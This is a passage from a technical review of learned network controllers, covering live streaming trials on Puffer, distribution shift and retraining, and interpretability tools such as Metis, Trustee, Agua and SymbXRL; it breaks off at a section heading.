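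In January 2020, the Puffer team tested a version of Pensieve retrained on throughput traces from Puffer. It improved on the original but remained significantly worse than both BBA and Fugu over a trial of 3.8 stream-years. A shift in connection speeds between training and deployment therefore explains at most part of Pensieve's weakness.

Several other factors could explain the rest. Network conditions in a replayed trace don't change in response to the controller, even when the trace was recorded on the network where the controller is deployed. Pensieve was still maximising bitrate, and it had to handle many different videos after being trained and tested mostly on one. The retraining test changed none of these factors, so it can't show how much each contributed.

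Yan and colleagues also tested whether Fugu became outdated. They normally retrained it every day on the previous two weeks of data, which took about six hours on a 48-core server. They compared this version with four that had last been trained in February, March, April and May 2019. Over 10.7 stream-years, daily retraining brought no measurable benefit, even though the oldest version reached an age of 11 months. The move from emulator to real network had been disastrous, but month-to-month changes on Puffer were too small or too harmless to matter. The team suggests that Puffer's audience may have been stable, and does not rule out that Fugu could fail badly on an unfamiliar network.

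In *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) compared the daily-retrained Fugu with the February 2019 version over almost 900 days. Retraining reduced stalls by 4.17% on average and improved picture quality by 0.17%. But the retrained version stalled only half as much as the old one in some months and twice as much in others. They blame this variation on the random choice of training examples. Most sessions are smooth and similar, so it was partly luck whether a day's sample included enough of the rare, difficult ones.

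Their alternative, Memento, estimates how many similar examples the training set already contains and mostly discards examples with many near-duplicates. It retrains the network only when the stored examples cover enough new conditions. In a 292-day live test, Fugu retrained in this way stalled 14% less than the February 2019 version, with picture quality about 0.1% lower. It retrained only seven times, four of them in the first eight days. For this controller, the mix of conditions in the training data seems to have mattered more than the data's age. The test also showed a limit of learning only to forecast. Forecasts for the rarest cases improved a good deal, but stalls fell only modestly because the planner and the buffer already absorb many forecast errors.

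### Why live comparisons take so long

Yan and colleagues calculated that it takes about 2 stream-years of data to reliably distinguish two schemes whose true performance differs by 15%. One reason is that stalls are rare, so a few bad connections can dominate a scheme's total stall time. Another is that viewing times range from seconds to many hours. Even two identical schemes would show considerably different results in a short trial, because one would happen to get more bad connections. Researchers can remove this source of luck in a simulator by running every scheme on the same trace, but each session in a live trial happens only once, under one scheme.

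Yan uses early data from the main trial to show how slowly its estimates became precise. The first day produced 17 stream-days of data and the first month 169, divided among five schemes. The confidence intervals were still wide after a month, and Yan considered the results reliable only after about 2.5 stream-years of data for each scheme.

Because error shrinks as 1/√n, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as much data. If detecting a 15% difference takes 2 stream-years of data, detecting 7.5% takes about 8 and detecting 1% takes about 450. In early 2020, Puffer was collecting about 60 stream-days of data per day. At that rate, collecting 2 stream-years would take all of the site's traffic for 12 days, and collecting 450 would take all of it for seven and a half years.

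This is also a serious obstacle to training a policy by trial and error on live viewers. Reinforcement learning has to detect whether a slightly different action led to a better reward, and on the internet, noise hides that effect. Yan suspected that such training was not yet feasible. Fugu's forecasts are much easier to learn from, because each chunk that arrives provides a download time to compare with a forecast. One stream-year contains nearly 16 million chunks of about two seconds each.

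Large companies have far more data, and Facebook's trial covered more than 30 million sessions. Facebook trained its Pensieve-like controller in simulation on over 100,000 traces from its own viewers, so the training conditions were unusually close to deployment. Mao and colleagues found a clear increase in bitrate, with 99% confidence intervals above zero on every day of the trial. The 0.4% fall in stalls is less certain, and Yan and colleagues judged it within statistical noise.

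The benefits at Facebook were larger on slow connections, where choosing a bitrate is harder. Below 500 kbps, the new controller delivered a 5.9% higher bitrate with 2.4% fewer stalls. Mao and colleagues attribute the modest overall result mainly to the fact that most of the trial's viewers were on well-connected laptops and desktops. The learned policy also had no inputs beyond those of the company's existing algorithm, which was finely tuned. The trial doesn't show whether a neural network is safe to run on live viewers, because Facebook deployed only the linear approximation.

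*Towards User-level QoE* (2025) reports another large commercial trial, of LingXi, a system that restricts learning in a different way. A hand-written rule picks the highest bitrate whose expected download time is less than β times the length of video in the buffer, and LingXi adjusts only β to suit the viewer. With 10 seconds buffered and β at 0.5, for example, the rule accepts a chunk that should arrive in under 5 seconds. An engineer can read the rule and the current value of β, but may not be able to tell why LingXi set that value.

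The trial used 8% of the service's traffic. For the first five days, neither group had LingXi, so the team could measure existing differences between the groups. For the next five days, one group had it. The resulting increase in viewing time was equivalent to about 45,000 extra active users in a group of 30 million, or 0.15%. An increase of that size may well matter to such a large service, but a trial the size of Puffer's could not have detected it.

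### The same controllers in other places

More data from one site can't show how a controller will behave elsewhere. The clearest warning comes from Gelato, which ran on Puffer as Maguro when trained with Plume and as Unagi when trained with random sampling. Patel and colleagues found that, in the year to October 2023, Maguro stalled 78% less than the February 2019 version of Fugu and had better picture quality. Their other figures imply that Unagi stalled about half as much as Fugu.

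In *Into the Wild*, Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) then tested both controllers outside Puffer. Their platform, ABR-Arena, ran streaming servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai, and randomly assigned a scheme to each session. They recruited viewers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Between February and June 2025, 11,156 people in 93 countries watched 510 hours of video in total.

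The ranking reversed, with Maguro's stall ratio 276.8% higher than Fugu's and Unagi's 264.8% higher. In São Paulo, Maguro and Unagi each spent more than 3% of the time stalled. BBA, which had come last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu but had worse picture quality. Fugu also did worse in São Paulo, where its stall ratio was 86.4% higher than in Ohio.

Every scheme stalled more in these settings than on Puffer, including BBA, which is not trained, so part of the increase must come from harder conditions. But harder conditions alone do not explain why Maguro and Unagi fell behind a simple rule that they had beaten on Puffer. Distribution shift is the natural explanation, since both had learned in simulation from traces of Puffer sessions. Plume's advantage also disappeared. Maguro had clearly beaten Unagi on Puffer but did no better than Unagi here. This would be expected if the recordings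 contained none of the new conditions, because Plume can only reweight what was recorded.

Fugu had also trained on Puffer data, as early as February 2019, and it coped much better. Hoffman and colleagues credit its hybrid design. This is plausible because a bad forecast still passes through a planner that explicitly accounts for the risk of a stall. But Fugu also uses TCP statistics that Maguro and Unagi do not have, and it trained on recorded download times instead of in a simulator. Determining which of these differences protected it would require changing them one at a time.

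The trial was small by Puffer's standards. If the four schemes had equal shares, each had about 128 hours. Scaled to that amount of data, the estimate of 2 stream-years for a 15% difference implies that the trial could distinguish schemes that differ by roughly 175%. This is only a rough guide, but the overall gaps between Fugu and the two newer controllers are well above that threshold. Comparisons within one region are much less reliable, because Zurich supplied 302 of the hours and Mumbai only 20, or about five hours per scheme.

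The sessions were also short, averaging 2 minutes and 45 seconds, while Puffer's viewers in 2019 stayed for half an hour on average. A player is most likely to stall at the start of a session, when its buffer is empty, and this period makes up more of a short session. Some of the trouble Maguro and Unagi had may come from a weakness at start-up that would matter less in longer sessions. Hoffman and colleagues add that their cloud-hosted servers may not resemble those of a large streaming company, which often places its servers close to viewers.

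Hoffman and colleagues paid their viewers to avoid survivorship bias. On Puffer, people whose video keeps freezing can leave and not come back, so over time the audience may come to consist of people with good connections. As evidence, the researchers cite the February 2019 version of Fugu, whose stall ratio was about 50% lower in February 2025 than in its first month. Nobody had retrained it, so the conditions must have changed. But home connections may also have improved over those six years, and the stall ratio alone can't separate the two causes. A more direct test would be to check whether viewers who had early stalls returned less often than others.

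Survivorship bias narrows the range of connections to which Puffer's results apply, though the comparisons remain fair because random assignment gives every scheme the same audience. It could also hide ageing in a controller. If viewers with difficult connections gradually leave, an old controller's job gets easier each month, and it may appear to keep up when it would have struggled with the original audience. Maguro and Unagi trained on recordings from April and May 2021, more than two years after Puffer's trial began, by which time many of the viewers with the worst connections may already have left.

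## Why individual actions are hard to interpret, and what decision trees reveal

In the live trials, Maguro and Unagi stalled far more in some places than in others, but engineers can't tell from a stall ratio which choices caused the stalls or why the controllers made them. They have to interpret individual actions, which several features of learned control make difficult. The most established remedy in networking is to train a readable decision tree to imitate the neural network.

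### Where the opacity comes from

Pensieve's policy takes in 25 numbers before each choice, and an engineer can't work out the effect of one without looking at the others. A low throughput reading is a good reason to lower the bitrate when the buffer is nearly empty, but it may not matter when the buffer holds 30 seconds of video. The weights don't help much to explain a particular choice, because the policy uses the same weights for every choice.

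A controller may also choose an action because of a pattern over time. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a moment when Gelato chose a low bitrate although its buffer was recovering. The time needed to deliver a two-second chunk had risen from 1 second to 3 and then fallen to 2. The latest reading alone could have come from a network that was recovering or from one that was getting worse. A single action is even less informative for Aurora, which adjusts its rate every few milliseconds or faster.

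Fugu's forecasts can be checked against the logs, but the logs contain no correct answer for a choice of bitrate or sending rate. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2021) give two examples from load balancing in *Enabling Robust DRL-Driven Networking Systems via Teacher-Student Learning*. In one, the controller sends a short job to a server where long jobs are already waiting, which is a mistake. In the other, it puts a long job behind other long jobs and leaves another server idle. This also looks like a mistake, but it may be a bet that the next jobs will be short and can use the idle server. The team proves that wrong decisions lower average performance, while risky ones make performance more variable. Someone who sees only the action often can't tell whether it is wrong or risky.

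The outcome of an action doesn't quickly show whether it was a good choice. A scheduling decision that assumes short jobs will come can be judged only after more jobs have arrived, and by then the controller has made further choices that also affect the result. When a video freezes, the cause may be the last bitrate chosen or one chosen several chunks earlier that drained the buffer.

All this makes faults hard to fix. An engineer who dislikes something a reinforcement-learning policy does can't correct it by editing a line of code. The engineer usually has to penalise the behaviour in the reward and retrain for hours or days, without knowing whether the new policy will behave any better.

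Operators also struggle to account for a controller's failures when they can't interpret its actions. Suppose a slicing controller gives voice calls too little capacity and breaks a service agreement. The operator can show the customer what the controller did, but not whether the cause was a badly weighted reward, a gap in the training data or a reasonable allocation for traffic that never came, so it can't show that it has removed the cause. Jacobs, Ferreira and Granville point out in *Enabling Self-Driving Networks with Machine Learning* that automated network decisions come too fast and too often for humans to check, so the operator can't have a person approve each action beforehand either.

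### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution explains a single action by scoring each input's influence on it. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, using the coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the inputs. Each input's score is the average change in the output when that input's value is revealed, across all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

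Suppose a policy chooses a high bitrate with a probability of 0.2 on average, 0.3 when the throughput reading is fast, 0.4 when the buffer is full, and 0.9 when both are true. Throughput adds 0.1 if it is considered first and 0.5 if it is considered second, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.3. The buffer adds 0.2 if first and 0.6 if second, so its score is 0.4. The two scores account for the full 0.7 increase, but they don't show that neither input has much effect without the other.

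The scores also apply to one decision at a time. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, warn that such explanations can mislead, depending on which decisions an engineer examines. *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) applied SHAP and other tools to neural networks that detect attacks, and found that the tools gave conflicting explanations for most of them.

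### Imitating a controller with a decision tree

A decision tree selects an action through a series of comparisons, such as whether the buffer holds less than five seconds of video. Each result leads to another comparison or to a leaf, which gives the action. A tree trained to imitate a controller is a surrogate model, a simpler model that people can read in the controller's place. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the controller's.

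*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to network controllers with Metis. Metis first runs the neural network on traces and records each state and the action the network output. These actions serve as the missing labels, although they are correct only as a description of what the network does. A standard algorithm then fits the tree by finding the input and threshold that best separate the recorded states by action, splitting the states there, and repeating the search within each group.

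A tree fitted only to the network's own sessions soon makes mistakes when it controls a player itself. If it matches 84% of the network's choices and its errors are independent, it has about a 17% chance of matching ten in a row. An error may put the player in a state that the network would never have reached, where the tree has no examples to follow. Metis therefore lets the tree depart from the network's path, then returns control to the network and records the network's choices from there. It adds these to the data, refits the tree, and repeats the process until the tree stays close to the network's path.

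Some errors also cost much more than others. Metis draws its training examples again, giving each recorded state s a weight proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from that state, and the second term is the expected total if the next action a is the worst available. Take the earlier player with 6 seconds of video in its buffer on a 1 Mbps link, and count only the next segment. Fetching it at 0.75 Mbps scores −1.35, while the worst choice, 4.3 Mbps, scores −45.31. The weight is 43.96. With 30 seconds buffered on a 3 Mbps link, the policy can score 2.85 and the worst choice scores −2.25, so the weight is only 5.10. The dangerous state would count between eight and nine times as heavily. In tests on Pensieve, this step improved the tree's QoE on 73% of traces.

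The full tree is usually too large to read, so Metis then prunes it by minimising the tree's error plus a fixed penalty for each leaf, which removes branches that add little accuracy. For Pensieve, this reduced the tree from about 1,000 leaves to 200. The whole conversion took less than 40 seconds.

The last step is to compare the tree with the network on n states kept out of training. The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of states where they agree:

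fidelity = (1/n) × (number of states where tree and network choose the same action)

Jacobs and colleagues designed a second system, Trustee, which works with any kind of model, including ones that classify traffic. It fits a decision tree to a random 30% of the data, finds cases where the tree and the model disagree, and adds the model's answers for those cases to the data. After 50 rounds, it picks the tree with the highest fidelity to the model and keeps only the k branches that cover the most examples. An engineer can set k in advance, typically to ten, to limit how much of the tree they have to read.

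Two runs of this procedure can produce different trees. In one test of 50 runs, most trees agreed closely with the others, but a few agreed only about 80% of the time. So Trustee normally repeats the procedure ten times and outputs the tree that agrees best with the rest. Unlike Metis, it works from a fixed dataset and doesn't use the tree to steer the system into new states.

### Faults that the trees helped to find

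Metis's tree for Pensieve made the same choice as the neural network 84.3% of the time. Its average QoE was still within 0.6% of the network's, so most of the differences must have been harmless on the test traces. The tree for the part of AuTO, a data-centre traffic scheduler, that handles long flows matched its network 93.6% of the time.

The Pensieve tree was surprising because its first comparisons used the last bitrate, whereas existing rules start from throughput or the buffer. Meng and colleagues rebuilt the neural network so that the last bitrate fed directly into its output layer. After retraining, its average QoE on test traces was 5.1% higher than the original's. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for an explanation than how plausible the explanation sounds.

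They also found that Pensieve almost never chose 1,200 or 2,850 kbps, two of its six bitrates. On a steady 3,000 kbps link, where 2,850 was always the best choice, it chose that bitrate for 0.4% of chunks and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree reproduced this fault but didn't explain it. It also wasn't needed to find the fault, which is visible from a count of the bitrates and which earlier researchers had reported. After looking at the network's output probabilities, the team suggested that training may have reinforced a few good actions until the others disappeared, or that Pensieve may not have encountered such conditions in training.

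The tree was more useful for the repair. Meng and colleagues added examples of the missing bitrates until each made up about 1% of the tree's training data. The new tree's QoE was about 1% higher on average than the neural network's, and they didn't need to retrain the network.

Trustee's clearest successes came from traffic classifiers. Jacobs and colleagues report fidelity of 0.99 to 1.00 for seven published models, including Pensieve, though heavy pruning can lower it. For the anomaly detector Kitsune, fidelity fell from 0.99 to 0.94 when they kept only three branches.

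One of the models was a neural network that identified VPN traffic almost perfectly. A decision tree with three comparisons reproduced all of its test decisions. Each comparison used a single byte near the start of the recording, and none of these bytes was related to VPNs. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the others had, so the same byte position held different information in the two groups, and the network had learned to recognise this difference in file format.

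Another model detected Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server send back data from its memory. The full tree had 899 nodes. After the researchers pruned it to three branches, the first comparison alone picked out every Heartbleed example, using the size of the largest packet the server sent. When they removed that input, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. In the recordings, they found that the attacker had never closed the connection. They then generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, and the model detected none of them.

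Engineers found this failure under distribution shift before deployment, using a tree built entirely from the original data. The tree only gave them a clue, because they also had to know how Heartbleed works and suspect that real attackers might behave differently.

### Reading one path through Gelato's tree

Patel and colleagues used Trustee to investigate why Gelato chose a low bitrate while the buffer was recovering. From 4,000 recorded states and actions, Trustee produced a tree with 195 decision nodes and a depth of 13. If every decision node is a two-way comparison, the tree has 196 leaves, and each leaf ends a separate rule. Pruning reduced the tree to 61 nodes and a depth of 10. Fidelity was 0.946 for the full tree and 0.949 for the pruned one, so the removed branches did not improve the tree's average match with Gelato's actions.

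For this state, the path through the pruned tree has seven comparisons involving the buffer, the sizes of chunks already chosen and the quality of upcoming chunks, at several points in time. In an example from Patel and colleagues, such a path begins with a buffer reading of at most 0.91, a chunk size of at most 0.05 and a past quality of at most 0.66, all from the previous time step.

The path narrows Gelato's many inputs to a few, and an engineer can test each threshold on the neural network. If the buffer reading is just under 0.91, for example, the engineer can raise it slightly, run the network again and see whether the bitrate changes. If it does, the threshold probably reflects something real in the policy. If it doesn't, the threshold may be an artefact of the tree, or both branches may lead to the same bitrate.

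The path doesn't explain why a recovering buffer wasn't enough. Its thresholds seem to use the scaled units of the network's inputs, so readers have to convert a figure like 0.05 before they can interpret it. A tree also can't directly express a trend such as "delivery is slower than it was a moment ago", so it has to break the trend into separate comparisons on individual readings.

In this case, delivery times had tripled shortly before, but Patel and colleagues do not list them among the inputs for the path. Their own method, which explains actions through broader concepts, attributes the low bitrate mainly to a badly degraded network. The tree may have used small past chunks as a proxy for slow delivery, since a controller fetches small chunks when the network is slow. An engineer who read only the path could easily conclude that chunk size caused the low bitrate.

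### High fidelity and rare states

Fidelity is an average, and failures tend to happen in unusual states. Suppose a tree matched a controller in none of the rarest 1% of states and in 95.9% of the rest. Its fidelity would be 0.99 × 0.959 = 0.949, the same as that of Gelato's pruned tree. Gelato's tree could therefore be wrong about rare states, though its fidelity doesn't show that it is. A situation that arises once in a thousand choices would appear about four times in 4,000 recorded states, and a branch that covers four examples is among the first that pruning removes.

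A decision tree is an even less reliable guide to the controller under conditions outside the training data. In the earlier example, capacity never fell below 3 Mbps in training. A tree fitted to the player's choices on those traces would have no basis for distinguishing 1 Mbps from 3 Mbps, so it would probably hold the bitrate at both. The neural network might hold or lower the bitrate at 1 Mbps, so the tree could give an engineer a clear but false account of what the controller was about to do.

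The VPN case shows that this can happen even at perfect fidelity. Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes that the tree used so that they no longer distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic. If the tree had captured the network's actual rule, the network would have misclassified every VPN example. Instead, the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The network had many shortcuts, but the tree contained only three bytes because those were enough to reproduce the network's answers on the recorded data. A controller's inputs overlap similarly because throughput, download times and past bitrates usually move together. A tree may use one input where the network uses another, and nobody would notice the difference until a shift stopped those inputs from moving together.

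Checking a tree's performance as well as its fidelity doesn't establish that it shows how the controller works. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a surrogate for a controller of the video game Ms. Pac-Man reached 82.9% fidelity but played badly, while a tree for another game matched only 54.7% of its controller's actions and played slightly better than the controller. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a tree that balanced a pole on a moving cart in all 50 test episodes. The tree switched rapidly between extreme forces, whereas the neural network pushed smoothly, so studying the tree wouldn't show how the network balanced the pole.

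Jacobs and colleagues defend tree surrogates by arguing that the smallest branches often reflect quirks of the training data and can be ignored when the aim is to explain a model's most important decisions. An engineer who wants more detail can raise k. They also acknowledge that although one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, failing to find one doesn't show that it can be trusted. Meng and colleagues accept that a tree can be wrong, but expect people to spot the rare errors because the explanations are concise.

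The first reply is convincing for finding flaws in a model's main patterns of behavior, and the VPN and Heartbleed cases support it. It is much weaker for a controller, whose most serious mistakes may all lie in the smallest branches. Meng and colleagues' expectation is hard to accept for a tree with 200 leaves, let alone the 2,000 they used for each part of AuTO. Their method of giving more weight to states where mistakes are serious is a better answer, but it works only on states that someone has recorded.

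Operators can avoid the problem of fidelity by deploying the tree in place of the network, which Meng and colleagues also propose. The path through the tree is then the actual rule behind each action. This resembles Facebook's choice of a linear formula. It also shortens loading times, since the Pensieve tree added 60 milliseconds to a web page's loading time while the neural network added more than nine seconds. But a readable controller can still perform badly in conditions it wasn't trained on, and Meng and colleagues say more study is needed on how well their trees generalise.

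Newer methods try to collect better examples. *ORCAID* (2026), a general reinforcement learning method, groups the states a policy has visited, adds random noise to the group centres, and records the policy's actions in the resulting states as well. This is easy because a neural network gives an output for any input. It should help near familiar conditions, but adding noise around visited states is unlikely to produce states that represent a sudden loss of most of a link's capacity. Systems such as REGUARD, which search for conditions in which a controller fails, could supply more relevant states.

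ORCAID also changes the tree itself, so that each comparison can combine several inputs and each leaf contains a linear formula instead of one fixed action. This could suit controllers like Aurora, whose actions are graded changes in sending rate. When Patel and colleagues applied Trustee to Aurora, with its actions divided into discrete steps, fidelity was only 0.215 for the full tree and 0.235 after pruning. Their measure counts near misses as complete failures, and some of the errors may have been near misses. Even so, a tree that disagrees with the controller more than three-quarters of the time is a poor guide even to its ordinary behaviour.

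*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses decision trees to explain risk rather than typical behaviour. A safety analysis first sorts states into three categories. In a safe state, every action carries little risk; in a critical state, some actions carry too much; and in a dangerous state, all of them do. Decision trees then explain why a state belongs in its category, and they are arranged in a hierarchy to avoid a single, very large tree. Risky states are explained even if they are rare. To apply this method to a network controller, engineers would first have to define what counts as unsafe and model how the network responds to each action. That model could leave out the same conditions as the training simulator.

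## Explaining actions in terms operators use

A decision tree explains each action by thresholds on individual inputs. Network engineers usually describe a situation in broader terms, such as an unstable connection or a buffer that is draining fast. Several newer methods try to explain a controller's actions in such terms. The most fully developed one for networking is Agua, by Patel and colleagues. It explains actions with concepts, which are short named descriptions of a situation, such as "volatile network throughput".

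### How Agua builds an explanation

Like some decision trees, Agua is a surrogate model, but it first scores a list of concepts and then derives the action from those scores. A large language model drafts the list by summarising a survey paper on the controller's task and naming the key concepts behind each possible action. An operator can then add, remove or reword concepts. A text-embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, helps find concepts that overlap too much.

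Patel and colleagues ended up with 16 concepts for Gelato, 8 for Aurora, and 10 for LUCID, a neural network that detects distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a server with traffic. They had to add concepts to the language model's drafts for video, and remove and adjust some in its drafts for congestion control.

Agua also needs examples of states in which each concept is present, but nobody has labelled thousands of controller states as "volatile" or "stable". The language model therefore describes each recorded state in words, using a template that covers how the network, the buffer and the viewer's experience changed over time. The embedding model then compares the description with each concept using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Agua sorts the similarities into low (up to 0.2), medium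 (0.2 to 0.6) and high (above 0.6).

Training then produces two functions. The first, δ, predicts these levels from h(x), the controller's internal representation of the input x. With 16 concepts at three levels each, it outputs 48 probabilities. The second function is linear and reproduces the controller's output y:

y = Wᵀδ(h(x)) + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Training penalises large weights, which encourages explanations that rest on a few concepts. The controller itself does not change. The language model has no role after training, so each explanation takes only a quick calculation.

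Because the second function is linear, an action's score is a sum with one term for each level of each concept. Suppose "extreme network degradation" has a 0.9 probability of being high, "recent network improvement" has a 0.6 probability of being high, and the weights of these two levels for the lowest bitrate are 2.0 and 0.5. The terms are 1.8 and 0.3, so degradation adds six times as much to the score as improvement. For display, Agua rescales the terms so that they are all positive and add up to the action's probability. This makes the concepts easy to rank, but a concept that counted against the action appears as a small positive bar.

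### One decision, and how well Agua imitates the controllers

Agua attributes Gelato's low bitrate during the buffer recovery mainly to "extreme network degradation", with a minor contribution from "recent network improvement". Both concepts fit the recorded delivery times. An operator can also ask what would have led Gelato to choose a different action. For it to choose a medium bitrate, "moderate network throughput" and "avoiding large quality fluctuations" would have had to be stronger. Patel and colleagues conclude that Gelato gave more weight to throughput than to the buffer.

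This explanation answers the operator's question much better than the tree did. As with a tree's thresholds, an engineer could test it by rerunning Gelato with faster delivery times. Until someone does, it remains a plausible hypothesis about the neural network.

The team measured fidelity on states kept out of training, using two different language models to build the explanations:

| Task | Controller or detector | Concepts | Fidelity with GPT-4o | Fidelity with Llama 3.3 |
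|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | Gelato | 16 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Congestion control | Aurora | 8 | 0.936 | 0.932 |
| DDoS detection | LUCID | 10 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

These figures are higher than those of Trustee's pruned trees on all three tasks, with by far the largest gap for Aurora. Agua has an advantage in this comparison, though, because it starts from the controller's internal representation, which is already shaped for choosing actions, while a tree works from the raw inputs.

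That advantage also makes fidelity weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. The 48 probabilities are continuous, so they can carry information about Gelato's choice that is unrelated to the concepts' names. Fidelity rose and then levelled off as the team added concepts, but extra concepts also give the linear function more numbers to work with. Training Agua on irrelevant concepts would show how much of its fidelity depends on having relevant ones.

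Patel and colleagues tested whether the concept labels were stable. When the language model described the same state repeatedly, the five strongest concepts overall reappeared in each description's top five more than 80% of the time. They also described 16 video states by hand and compared the resulting concepts with those from the model's descriptions. Recall for the top five was just over 0.72, so typically one or two of the five differed.

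Agua has helped engineers repair a controller, Aurora, whose throughput swung widely even when link conditions seemed stable. Agua's explanations over longer intervals linked the sharp cuts to "rapidly increasing latency". The engineers inferred that Aurora lacked context for judging latency, so they added average latency to its inputs and lengthened its history from 10 steps to 15. They also changed two training settings. The retrained controller stayed close to the link's full capacity. Because they made several changes at once, it isn't certain that the diagnosis was right, but the explanation gave them a starting point.

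### Tracking concepts to detect distribution shift

Agua can also compare the concepts behind a controller's decisions at different times. Patel and colleagues ran Gelato on its training data, which were Puffer traces from April and May 2021, and on newer Puffer traces from June 2024. They explained the states in each trace together, tagged the trace with its three strongest concepts, and compared how common each concept was in the two sets.

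Volatile throughput, rapidly depleting buffers, recent network improvement and complex content had become more common, while stable buffers and extreme network degradation had become less common. A plot of throughput had already shown that the distribution had changed considerably, but the concepts described the change in a form that suggests what to do about it.

The experiment is a limited test of detection. It compared two datasets three years apart, without setting a threshold for raising an alarm or counting false alarms, so it cannot show how soon Agua would have detected the change. Agua also describes every state with its existing list of concepts, so a new kind of radio interference might register as "volatile network throughput", and an operator would see a familiar problem becoming more common. Patel and colleagues suggested in an earlier workshop paper that an operator could monitor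 concepts and switch to a hand-written rule when a concept appears that the controller handles badly, but they did not test this.

The team then used the shift to guide retraining. They retrained one version of Gelato only on newer traces dominated by concepts that had become more common, and another on all the newer data. The first reached a higher average QoE, overall and on slow traces, and improved more steadily. The second had not matched the first after more than 10 million training steps.

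This result is promising, but the experiment did not include a version trained on an equally small subset chosen by a simpler method. Selecting traces by statistical features, as Plume does, might have worked just as well.

The workshop paper shows why operators should also check what retraining makes worse. The team retrained Gelato only on traces dominated by "extreme network degradation". QoE rose significantly on slow traces and stayed similar overall. When the team broke the results down by concept, they found slight declines where the buffer was depleting rapidly, which the overall average did not show.

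### What the concepts leave out

An Agua explanation can contain only the concepts on its list. In 2026, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, measured how much the three lists leave out. Each input i has an internal representation zᵢ, which is a point in a space of many dimensions, and each concept has a direction in that space. Projecting zᵢ onto the space that the concept directions span gives ẑᵢ, the part of the representation that the concepts can express. Completeness is the share of the variance that survives:

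κ = variance of ẑ / variance of z

The 16 directions captured only 13.3% of the variance for video streaming, 8.7% for congestion control and 12.7% for DDoS detection. Low figures are unsurprising because the representations had 3,096 dimensions. If the variance were spread evenly, 16 directions would capture about 0.5% of it.

Niedermayer and colleagues therefore added a second measure that ignores minor variation. It takes the directions in which the representation varies most and keeps as many as the concepts can cover almost completely. The score is the share of the total variance that those directions contain. Congestion control scored about 76%, which the team classes as substantial completeness (70 to 90%). The other two tasks scored about 58% and 63%, or moderate completeness (50 to 70%), but the paper's text and chart are inconsistent about which of the two scored higher.

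Concepts can have high fidelity and still be incomplete, because fidelity depends only on the output, while completeness counts all the variation in the representation, whether or not it affects the output. For example, a representation might have two independent parts, with variances of 1 and 9, and the controller's action might depend only on the first. A concept aligned with the first part could reproduce every action, giving a fidelity of 100% but a completeness of 10%. A concept aligned with the second would have a completeness of 90% and reveal nothing about the action. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss features that vary little but are critical to decisions.

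A feature missing from Agua's explanations matters most if it begins to affect the controller's actions in new conditions. For example, a video controller might represent a network feature that rarely changes the bitrate it chooses on the test traces but often does after a shift. Agua's fidelity on the test traces would not reveal this change, and its explanations would omit the feature.

The second measure may also be weak evidence about the concepts. If the method keeps at most eight dimensions, eight concepts will normally cover them completely, but so would eight random directions, because any eight independent directions fill an eight-dimensional space. The score of 76% may therefore show mainly that eight dimensions hold about three-quarters of the variance. Repeating the calculation with random directions would settle this.

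It is also unclear whether the study measured the controllers' own representations. It reports 3,096 dimensions for all three models, but the original Aurora's hidden layers are far smaller. The study may instead have analysed text embeddings of the kind used to build the explanations. If so, its figures show how well the concepts cover the language model's descriptions, not how well they cover the controller's reasoning.

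### Logical rules that can steer a controller

In *SYMBXRL*, Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025) present SymbXRL, which they designed for mobile networks. It describes states and actions in first-order logic, a formal language for properties, relationships and rules. Each measurement becomes a term that gives its direction of change and its quartile. For example, inc(users, Q4) means that the number of users has risen and is now in the top quarter of the values seen so far. SymbXRL then counts how often terms occur together and draws a graph of how often one kind of action follows another.

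The team used it to compare two versions of a slicing controller, one rewarded mainly for high throughput and the other mainly for keeping queues short in a slice for urgent traffic. The second version was only slightly better at keeping those queues short. Changing the reward weights changed the behaviour less than an engineer might expect, which is useful to know before deployment.

An operator can also write rules in the same terms. For example, if a controller decides which of seven users a base station with many antennas serves at each step, the rule notSchedule(aₜ, 6) forbids it to serve user 6. SymbXRL searches for similar past states in which the controller's action satisfied the rule, and substitutes the action that had the highest reward. When Duttagupta and colleagues applied this rule for about 500 steps, the controller's reward was higher than without the rule. Deleting user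 6 from each action instead reduced the reward.

Without any such rule, SymbXRL can substitute past actions purely to increase the reward. Over 10 test episodes of the same scheduling task, this raised the median cumulative reward by 11.76%, compared with 0.07% for Metis's decision tree. The gain shows that the symbolic terms keep enough detail to find comparable situations, but not that people understand them, since the team assessed the clarity of the explanations only through its own qualitative analysis.

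Both the rules and the labels become less reliable under distribution shift. The action that worked best in similar past states may work poorly if the network now responds differently. The labels depend on quartiles of the values seen so far. If every user's throughput halved permanently, readings that once counted as ordinary would eventually count as high, and an operator who read only the labels could miss the decline.

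### Controllers that use forecasts

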